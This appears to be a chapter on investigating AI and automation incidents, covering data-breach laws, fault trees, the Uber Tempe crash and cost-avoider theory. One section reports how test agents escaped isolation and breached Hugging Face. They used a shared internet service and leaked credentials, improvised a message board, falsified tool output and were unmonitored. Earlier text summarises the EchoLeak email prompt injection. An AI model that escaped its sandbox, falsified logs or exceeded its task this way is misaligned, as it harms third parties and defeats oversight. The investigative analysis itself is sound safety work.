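A split of this kind would rest on measurements, unlike a guess that the model was 70% responsible for the deletion on Replit. But it divides the effect of two particular fixes, not the blame for the failures. A shorter training course would reduce the share credited to users, even if their behaviour caused just as many problems. The averages are also a poor guide to which fix to buy. The better model adds 7 points on average, but an organisation that has already trained its staff would gain 6 and one that hasn't would gain 8.

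The two fixes overlap when measured in percentage points but seem to reinforce each other when measured in proportions. Separately they remove 8 and 10 points, but together they remove only 16. Proportionally, fixing the model cuts failures by 40% and training cuts them by 50%. If these cuts applied independently, 6% of cases would still fail, but the actual rate is 4%. It is therefore better to publish all four failure rates (with neither fix, with each fix alone, and with both) than only the credit assigned to each fix.

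Such a trial also needs many participants. The difference between the two credits (9 and 7 points) always equals the difference between the two groups that received only one fix (here 12% and 10%). With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for that 2-point difference is about 4 points, so the trial would show that both fixes work, but not that training matters more than the model. Adding a third factor, such as more time for staff to check answers, would require eight groups and an average over six orders.

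### When a law changes the incentives

If a law changes the incentives of only some companies, and its timing is unrelated to the outcome, researchers can compare those companies with the rest almost as if someone had assigned them at random. This is called a natural experiment.

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had passed laws that required companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. Without such a law, a company could stay silent about a breach while its customers dealt with the identity theft that followed. The laws shifted some of this cost to the company, which had to pay for letters and call centres and might lose customers. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the laws' different dates to estimate their effect on identity theft.

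To illustrate the method, suppose that reports of identity theft rise from 80 to 90 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and from 60 to 75 in a state that doesn't. Reports rose by 10 in the first state and by 15 in the second, so if both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law prevented 5 reports per 100,000 people. The law would seem to have failed if the first state's 90 reports were compared only with the other state's 75, or only with its own earlier 80.

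The real study applied this reasoning to all 50 states in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, adjusting for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. It found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. The estimate changed as the researchers gathered more data. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version, covering the years up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%. In a later manuscript, Romanosky and colleagues put it at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

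The comparison would be misleading if states passed these laws because identity theft was getting worse. The researchers checked whether states with more identity theft had acted earlier or faster, and found no sign that they had. Chance played a part in California, which passed the first law. One sponsor attributed the law's passage partly to a spelling error and a news story on page three.

A new law can also change what people report. Publicity about the law may lead more victims to complain, which would hide some of its benefit. The researchers adjusted for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and the result held. They did not use the number of known breaches to measure success, because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches will make breaches look more common even if security improves. A law on reporting AI incidents could have the same effect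 on incident databases.

### Why the effect of the law doesn't settle the origin

Even if the laws reduced identity theft, that doesn't prove companies had neglected security because of bad incentives, because customers who are told of a breach can also protect themselves, for instance by blocking new credit in their name. Romanosky and colleagues could not separate the two effects, though they cite evidence that many people did little. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring on offer.

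Later research supports both explanations. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that after the laws took effect, companies had fewer breaches and became more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their IT controls. This evidence points to incentives because it shows companies changing their behaviour.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states and examined the laws' provisions separately. The basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3% to 5%, and a duty to notify state regulators as well reduced them by about 10%. But reports rose by about 5% where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk. Kesari concludes that provisions that helped consumers limit the damage were the most effective, and that trying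 to punish companies through their reputation may backfire. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the overall effectiveness of these laws as still "far from settled".

### What an AI equivalent would need

A similar study of AI would need a rule that makes some organisations bear more of the losses from AI failures but does not apply to comparable ones. Companies that develop leading models are poor subjects because there are few of them and they tend to sell the same model everywhere. If a law in one state led a company to improve its model, customers in other states would benefit too, and a comparison between states would show no effect.

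Organisations that use AI would be easier to compare. Suppose one state makes hospitals liable for harm from an AI assistant's errors and a neighbouring state does not. If hospitals in both states use the same version of the assistant with the same settings, the technology stays the same. If fewer errors then reach patients in the state with the new rule, incentives probably contributed to the vulnerability. To explain how the incentives worked, researchers would also have to record what the hospitals changed, such as training, staffing or the time doctors have to check the assistant's work.

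The study would also need a measure of errors that doesn't rely on hospitals' own reports. Liability gives hospitals a reason to hide errors, so a fall in reported errors could mean that they made fewer or that they hid more. Outside reviewers could examine a random sample of patient records from both states, covering the periods before and after the change. They would also need to know how often doctors used the assistant, because hospitals might respond to liability by using it less.

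Public AI incident databases are too small to detect a 6% reduction in incidents after a new law. Romanosky and colleagues could detect a reduction of about that size in identity theft because Americans filed an average of almost 239,000 reports a year. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in total in March 2026. If half of these had occurred before a new law, a 6% reduction would mean about 41 fewer incidents afterwards, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

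## Investigating an incident that has several origins

Researchers can repeat a failure in an experiment with one thing changed, but investigators of a death or a break-in have to explain a single event from whatever records survive. They also have to decide how far back to trace its causes, since almost every failure is partly the result of an earlier one.

### From records to causes

The basic procedure has five steps:

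1. Preserve the technical logs and the organisation's own records.
2. Build a timeline of what happened and of what each person knew at the time.
3. List the safeguards that should have prevented or limited the harm.
4. Ask why each safeguard did not hold, and note the evidence for the answer.
5. Stop at a condition that a particular person or organisation can change.

Sidhu and colleagues explain why investigators must start with two kinds of record. Logs of an agent's actions and permissions show how the system departed from its intended operation. Records of design changes, accepted risks and approvals can show whether the organisation's decisions contributed to the incident.

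AI companies may keep logs only briefly or not at all. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The paper recommends keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account.

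The last step keeps an investigation from stopping too early or too late. In the Replit case, stopping at "the agent ignored the freeze" would be too early, and continuing to "software companies are in a hurry" would be too late. The missing separation between databases is about the right place to stop, because Replit could fix it.

### Fault trees, control structures and agent logs

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the harm and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An "and" gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an "or" gate means that one is enough. If the failures are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

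"and" gate: p₁ × p₂ × p₃

"or" gate: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose a self-driving test car has three protections: its own software, the manufacturer's emergency brake and a human operator. If each misses one hazard in ten, all three will miss one in 1,000. If engineers switch off the manufacturer's brake, the figure rises to one in 100. If the operator has also got used to software that rarely needs help, and now misses four in ten, it rises to one in 25, which is 40 times the original rate even though the software is no worse.

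The operator's lapse in this example depends partly on how well the software usually works, so a fault tree that treated the two as independent would underestimate the risk. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a different method around such relationships. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, which is possible even if no component has broken.

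Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST, starts with a map of who controls what. An operator controls a car, managers control the operator's working conditions, and a regulator sets conditions for the company. The investigator asks what each one did, what feedback they received and what they believed about the thing they controlled. The method is good at explaining why a mistake seemed reasonable to the person who made it. But it gives no probabilities, and it requires interviews and internal documents that outsiders rarely get.

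Ezell and colleagues adapt this kind of analysis to AI agents. They divide possible causes into three groups and link each group to the records that could confirm or rule it out.

| Group | What it covers | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, change logs, logs from each component |
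| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | User prompts, retrieved pages and emails, tool permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which lead more directly to the harm. "Cognitive error" describes a flaw in an agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The agent's written reasoning can help investigate all three, but it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action.

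EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email extract confidential files through Microsoft's Copilot, shows why these records matter. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had distinguished them and followed the hidden commands anyway. Better labelling of outside text might help in the first case but not in the second.

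The framework draws on an aviation system that also classifies supervision and organisational influences, but its own three groups have no separate category for a manager's staff cuts or a regulator's failure to ask questions. It is therefore most useful for reconstructing what an agent did. Leveson's method is better for finding out why people gave the agent that task and those permissions, and investigators can use a fault tree to check which combinations of failures were enough to cause the harm.

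### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* in 2019. The investigators had the car's recorded data, video of the operator and access to Uber's staff.

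The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting where she would go, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

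The software identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 43 mph that brakes firmly (at 7 metres per second squared) over its last 22 metres hits at about 17 mph. Without the delay, the crash would probably have been much less severe, but the car might still have hit her.

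Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking system. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but only a large error would reverse it.

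The operator's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Video showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up again only about a second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

Uber had made such attention less likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Managers could review video from inside the cars but rarely did. The unit that ran the tests had no safety division. It also had no safety plan, and Arizona did not require one.

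| Safeguard | What the evidence shows | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | It changed its classification repeatedly and ignored Herzberg's earlier movements | A stable classification would have led it to brake in time |
| Uber's emergency braking | Engineers had built in a one-second delay | Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed |
| Volvo's emergency brake | Uber had disabled it | It would probably have prevented the death, according to simulations |
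| Operator | She looked away often, including just before the crash | Long periods without problems had made her less attentive |
| Uber's supervision | It removed the second operator and rarely reviewed video | A second person or regular reviews would have kept her attentive |
| State oversight | Arizona did not require a safety plan | Officials would have spotted the weaknesses in a plan and insisted on changes |

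Simulations support the inference about Volvo's brake, and research on automation supports the one about the operator's attention. The inference about Arizona is weaker, because officials who receive a plan may approve it without noticing that a brake is disabled.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's risk assessment, supervision and safety culture as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. The report's findings do not include the pressure to impress a new chief executive that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. That pressure may have been real, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the delay and the disabled brake.

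### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit software weaknesses. Agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

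The test was one contributing factor. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This is good evidence that tasks without a reachable solution encouraged the agents to look for other routes, although some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible.

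Training probably contributed too, but the evidence is less direct. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task and had sometimes received a reward for doing so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this "may have contributed" to the July incident. The increase in probing during training fits that explanation, but comparing the model with a similar one that had never received such rewards would be a much better test.

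Several safeguards were missing or weak. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. That made isolation more important. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. Many research jobs used the same credentials for this service, and it had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests.

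People also had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the people who later led the response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
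| 5 July | Investigators found that someone had taken over the internal service | They removed the shared credentials, blocked known routes and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity | They began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them to Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance on 5 July, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. At least part of the problem was therefore that information did not reach the people who needed it, which a better detector would not have fixed. OpenAI's new rule more directly addresses the decision whether to pause an activity. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert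 is false.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder entered through a weakness in the company's own data-processing system, which could run code hidden in a data set. The agents also used 14 working credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed in a public data set. The users' carelessness made the break-in easier, but it did not cause the agents' behaviour.

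| Safeguard | What the evidence shows | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents reached the internet through a shared service with unknown flaws | Independent barriers would have contained them |
| The model's training | Unauthorised probing increased during a training run | Rewards in training produced the behaviour in July |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests | An alert would have led someone to stop the tests |
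| OpenAI's response | Staff had seen warning signs since late May | Earlier escalation would have prevented the break-in |
| Hugging Face's data processing | Data sets could run code on its servers | Closing this route earlier would have stopped the agents, not just delayed them |
| Hugging Face's alerting | It now alerts staff within minutes on any day of the week | The response had been slower because the break-in took place over a weekend |

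OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, and for its retrospective analysis it tuned its monitors to detect this kind of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitors of early July would have worked. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

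There is little evidence about economic pressure. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". This shows that security and speed conflicted after the incident, but not that a wish for speed caused tests to resume on 7 July. To find out, an investigator would need the messages and minutes from that week.

Early accounts of an incident can also be wrong about causes. In its July statement, OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to the test. In August, it added that many of them had already found the answer they needed days before. They continued because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that the grading software would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not. A company that acted only on the July account might have hidden the answers better and overlooked the agents' false assumption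 about grading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the event primarily as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators know which warning came before the disaster, so they can easily overestimate how clear it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told different groups different endings, then asked them to estimate how likely each outcome had been. People tended to rate the ending they had been told as more likely, even though most of these endings were false.

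The decision of 27 June should therefore be judged by what the staff knew then. They were running a test of hacking ability, in which strange network activity is normal. But they had also seen agents exchange messages, which the test did not allow. The decision was more understandable than it looks now, but there were some warning signs. OpenAI's technical report and the accompanying post, both published on the same day, differ slightly on this point. The report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the post says they "should have".

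Hugging Face faced a similar problem. In a later account quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company says it had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful route hidden among thousands of failed attempts. A timeline that lists only the successful steps makes the attack look much easier to detect than it was. Investigators can reduce this bias by including the false alarms and dead ends that staff were handling at the time.

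### Stopping at the operator, or at the model

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another error, which is holding an operator responsible for a system that the operator had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

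Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. A county attorney had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Yet it was Uber that had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, added the one-second delay and removed the operator's colleague from the car. But she was supposed to watch the road and had the means to stop the car. Investigators can hold her responsible for looking away and still ask why Uber relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

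Investigators can make the same error with a model in place of a person. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) objects that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" explains little, because people had switched off the filters and built the weak isolation. This correction is useful, but OpenAI's later evidence about training suggests that the model's behaviour also needs explaining. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face this time, but it would not have made the model less likely to look for a way out.

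### Making "culture" testable

The NTSB attributed Uber's failures in supervision and risk assessment to an inadequate safety culture. That may well be right, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence of a bad culture is the failures it is supposed to explain.

A suspected cause is more useful to investigators when it is stated as a claim that someone could disprove. At Uber, for example, operators may have used their phones because they had learned that managers did not watch the video. If so, phone use should fall when managers start reviewing random recordings and responding to what they find. If it doesn't, boredom or long shifts may be a better explanation.

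In OpenAI's case, the claim might be that on-call staff had no clear way to report strange model behaviour that did not look like an ordinary security problem. The company could check its new procedure by staging a harmless warning and measuring how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a test. It could repeat this at night and at weekends, with staff who don't know the warning is staged.

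### What outsiders usually cannot see

No single organisation had all the evidence in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI had records of its agents but did not connect them to the intrusion until 20 July, when the two companies compared credentials and other traces. A reporter or an academic would have had neither set of logs.

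Even invited investigators may see only part of the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it disclosed any removal important to its conclusions.

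The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, far more than outsiders normally get. But the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and most were missing a small amount of activity. Because they were too long for people to read in full, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

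The logs may not be entirely reliable. METR found clear signs of falsified tool output in at least 96 transcripts, apparently from small experiments by the agents. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but only someone with access to both could check. Investigators therefore need log copies that the agent cannot alter.

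Human decisions are even harder to reconstruct from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report doesn't include its employees' reasoning. This matters little for understanding the technical causes, but without that reasoning outsiders can't explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. The staff may have misread the evidence, lacked the authority to stop the test or feared the consequences of a delay, and each would need a different remedy. Regulators may be able to demand records of the staff's reasoning, but most other outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish.

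## Deciding who should act, and by what kind of measure

Investigators of a case like the Uber crash or the Hugging Face break-in can find half a dozen conditions that somebody could have changed. Few organisations have the resources to change them all, and the person who made the last mistake is often badly placed to prevent the next one. An older rule from legal scholars helps decide who should act, and another from safety specialists helps decide which kind of measure to try first.

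### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest, least or best cost avoider, terms that the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* treats as equivalent. Unlike a fault rule, under which a court looks for someone who behaved badly, Calabresi's rule may require a company to pay even if it did nothing blameworthy, because it was in the best position to prevent the harm.

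"Cheapest" refers to more than the price of a precaution. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe three kinds of cost that he wanted to minimise together:

- **Primary costs:** the injuries themselves and the effort of avoiding them.
- **Secondary costs:** the burden of bearing a loss, which can ruin one person but hardly affects a large group that shares it.
- **Tertiary costs:** the expense of running the system, such as courts and lawyers.

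A chatbot provider, unlike a patient who acted on bad advice, can spread a loss over millions of customers. But if every small loss leads to a lawsuit, the legal fees may exceed the savings from making the provider liable.

The rule also requires information that people often lack. Before an accident, a provider and a deployer may each believe that the other could prevent it more cheaply, so neither acts.

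A more serious objection is that the cheapest avoider may be the victim. Someone can avoid fake nude pictures by keeping all photographs of themselves off the internet, which costs no money. Part of the answer is that withdrawing from public life is still a real loss. But a society may also refuse to put that duty on victims even when they are the cheapest avoiders, and the rule gives no reason why it shouldn't. The rule works best for choosing among the organisations that build, sell and deploy a system.

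### Removing a hazard before warning about it

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures by how well they generally work. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels and recommends starting with the most effective. The table applies these levels to the AI assistant that reads a company's public mailbox and can send files.

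| Level | In a workplace | In the mailbox case |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | Remove the assistant's ability to send files |
| Substitution | Use a less dangerous chemical | Let it send only links that require a login |
| Engineering controls | Install ventilation | Have software block files to unknown addresses |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit their hours of exposure | Train staff and make them approve each file |
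| Personal protective equipment | Hand out masks | Ask customers to confirm unusual invoices by phone |

The last row fits loosely, since the closest equivalent to a mask is a precaution that each exposed person takes alone. Measures near the top rank higher because they work even when nobody is paying attention, while those near the bottom need people to do the right thing every time. In a related guide, NIOSH describes measures aimed at individuals as "the very last resort". An approval button protects the company only if somebody reads the request, even though it looks like an engineering control. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

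Timing also affects the choice of measure. According to *Hierarchy of Controls*, an archived NIOSH page, elimination and substitution may be cheap and simple while a process is still being designed, but they tend to be the hardest measures to introduce later. A company can leave file-sending out of a new assistant at almost no expense, but removing it two years after launch may disrupt customers who have come to rely on it in their daily work.

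The hierarchy ranks measures by effectiveness and does not account for how useful the hazard is. A factory can often replace a solvent and keep working as before, but some customers bought the assistant because it sends files, and removing that function would remove what they paid for. The hierarchy is therefore a good order in which to look for options, but choosing among them still requires comparing their drawbacks.

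### When a design change is cheaper than training

Suppose 10,000 people in various companies use an AI agent that can share files with anyone unless the user changes a setting. Many never change it, and 20 times a year a confidential file gets out, at an average loss of $50,000, or $1 million a year in total. The weakness comes partly from user behaviour, because users could have chosen the safer setting, so one possible remedy is to train them. Another is for the provider to make the safer setting the default.

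| | Training | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Incidents prevented | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Loss prevented | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Net result | $250,000 lost | $300,000 gained |

These invented figures can support a decision without being exact. Training would have to prevent 40% of incidents to pay for itself, while the safer default would have to prevent 30%, half its estimated effect. Doing both is no better than changing the default alone, because if training prevented 15% of the eight remaining incidents, it would save another $60,000 but cost $400,000.

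Training could still make sense for just the 500 users who handle the most sensitive files. At $40 per person, the course would cost $20,000, and it would pay for itself if it prevented one incident every two and a half years.

The table leaves out users' time. If an hour of work is worth $50, the $300,000 gain disappears once the new default takes each user 36 minutes a year, or about nine seconds per working day. A default that interrupts people every morning could therefore do more harm than good. The password rules that Adams and Sasse studied placed similar hidden burdens on users.

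The provider may never introduce even a good default. If the customers bear the whole loss, the provider would spend $300,000 and save nothing, which is the externality problem again. The provider would gain from the change only if it bore more than half of the loss. The customers could also pay the provider to make the change, and any price between $300,000 and $600,000 would leave both sides better off.

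One large customer might well make that deal. But if there are 100 customers with 100 users each, each customer would save only $6,000 a year on average, and would do best if the other 99 paid. Each would also have an incident only about once in five years, so many might not notice the problem.

A weakness in the technology may likewise be cheapest to address through behaviour. For example, lawyers can look up the court decisions they cite, so they are plausibly the cheapest avoiders of made-up ones, although sanctions have not stopped the false citations. Court filing software that looked up every citation automatically might be cheaper still, and it would not depend on a tired person's diligence.

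Knowing where a vulnerability came from still helps to predict what will happen after the repair. A safer default, for example, protects users who never open the settings. But if the provider chose the old default to make the product look easy to use in demonstrations, the provider's next feature may well have the same weakness.

### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence on where specialists would place the duty to act. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on 24 risks, but only for risks they knew about.

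They rated AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. They rated companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. The survey defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity to harm, so these ratings measure susceptibility rather than weaknesses in a system.

The experts assigned responsibility very differently. Their median ratings were 4 to 5 for developers of general-purpose models on nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it received medians of 2 to 3. One expert wrote that giving them responsibility would reinforce harm "by misplacing accountability". Another held developers primarily responsible because they decide the design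 and settings such as defaults.

Some experts disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were responsible for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives. This argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse of a general tool. It is much weaker for the file-sharing agent, because a safer default doesn't limit what the agent can do for anyone who changes the setting.

The ratings can't show who the cheapest avoider is, because the survey combined obligation, ability and causal influence in a single score and didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost. The panel may also lean towards regulation, since only nine of its members worked at leading AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

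Still, it is normal in other industries for the people harmed by failures to be different from those who must prevent them. Passengers are the most vulnerable to aviation failures, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent them. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability hold them to that duty, while comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

Sharing the duty more widely could help, because one actor's safeguard may catch what another's misses. It can also create what the survey team calls an "accountability sink", where everybody is partly responsible and nobody acts. In the file-sharing example, the provider could point to the settings page, the customer to the provider's default and the user to the lack of training. Naming one party for each measure makes it harder to pass responsibility around in this way.

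### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines which measures people take, using 9,705 entries from the three main incident archives, with one news article per entry. A language model extracted the reported responses, and 6,893 entries received labels. An entry could have up to five labels, so the shares below overlap. The ranges show the differences between the archives.

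| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8% to 16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

Journalists hear about a lawsuit more easily than about a change to a model, and a company that stays silent rarely makes the news, so news coverage is not good evidence that organisations prefer lawsuits to repairs. The labels also include promises. After errors in AI-written articles at the news site CNET, managers told staff in January that they would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February they were reportedly preparing to start again.

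The researchers did not test whether any response reduced harm. They also did not record where each weakness came from, so the figures can't show how often a response suited the origin of the weakness it addressed.

Individual cases are more informative. The researchers traced five entries about false citations in New York, Utah and California. Courts imposed penalties in all three states, including $31,000 for two law firms in California. The Utah firm also dismissed the law clerk who had prepared the filing. The entries contain no report of a restriction on an AI tool or a lasting change in how a firm worked. Firms may have made changes that went unreported, but dismissing one clerk does not help the next clerk avoid the same mistake.

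In the Air Canada case, a British Columbia tribunal put the cost on a party that could fix the problem. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada was almost certainly the cheapest avoider, because it could correct the chatbot once for everybody, whereas each customer would have had to check the answer against the airline's written policy. But C$812 is a weak incentive for an airline if few misinformed customers complain.

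### Common mismatches

One common mistake is to train users against a flaw they cannot see. A course on suspicious messages would not have helped against EchoLeak, for example, because the employee who asked Copilot a question had nothing suspicious to notice. Before buying such a course, it helps to ask what an alert and well-informed person would have done differently. If the answer is "nothing", the money should go to the provider's software or to limits on what the assistant can reach.

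The opposite mistake is to patch a model but leave in place the incentive that produced the weakness. A developer embarrassed by researchers' findings can train its model to refuse harmful requests in Zulu. If it still has no budget for languages with few paying customers, somebody will find the same weakness in another language. The patch is worth having, but the budget or the rule that determines it also has to change.

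Changing incentives can also fail if no technical fix exists. Making providers pay for every successful prompt injection would not give them a way to make a model reliably separate instructions from data. They would probably restrict what their products can do, raise prices or buy insurance. That may be the right outcome for a product that does more harm than good, but lawmakers who expect a complete fix will be disappointed.

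A duty can also go to someone who lacks the access to carry it out, such as a business that builds an agent on a model it can't inspect. It can reasonably be responsible for the permissions it grants the agent, but it can do little more about weaknesses in the model itself than test from outside, change supplier or stop using the product.

### Why social weaknesses are hard to patch

Some weaknesses lie in ordinary habits that no provider or deployer controls. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Security researchers often publish software flaws because the vendor can then repair them quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this reasoning holds for AI, which can imitate people and so exploit how they deal with one another.

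Their main example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. This habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and no software update can remove it. Warning the public also has a drawback, since people who learn to distrust what they hear may stop believing true things.

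Automatic detection of cloned voices is a limited solution. Someone would have to monitor private calls. If one call in 100,000 uses a cloned voice and a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every fake, and most people would soon ignore it. Attackers can also use a detector to refine their fakes, which is a reason not to make it freely available.

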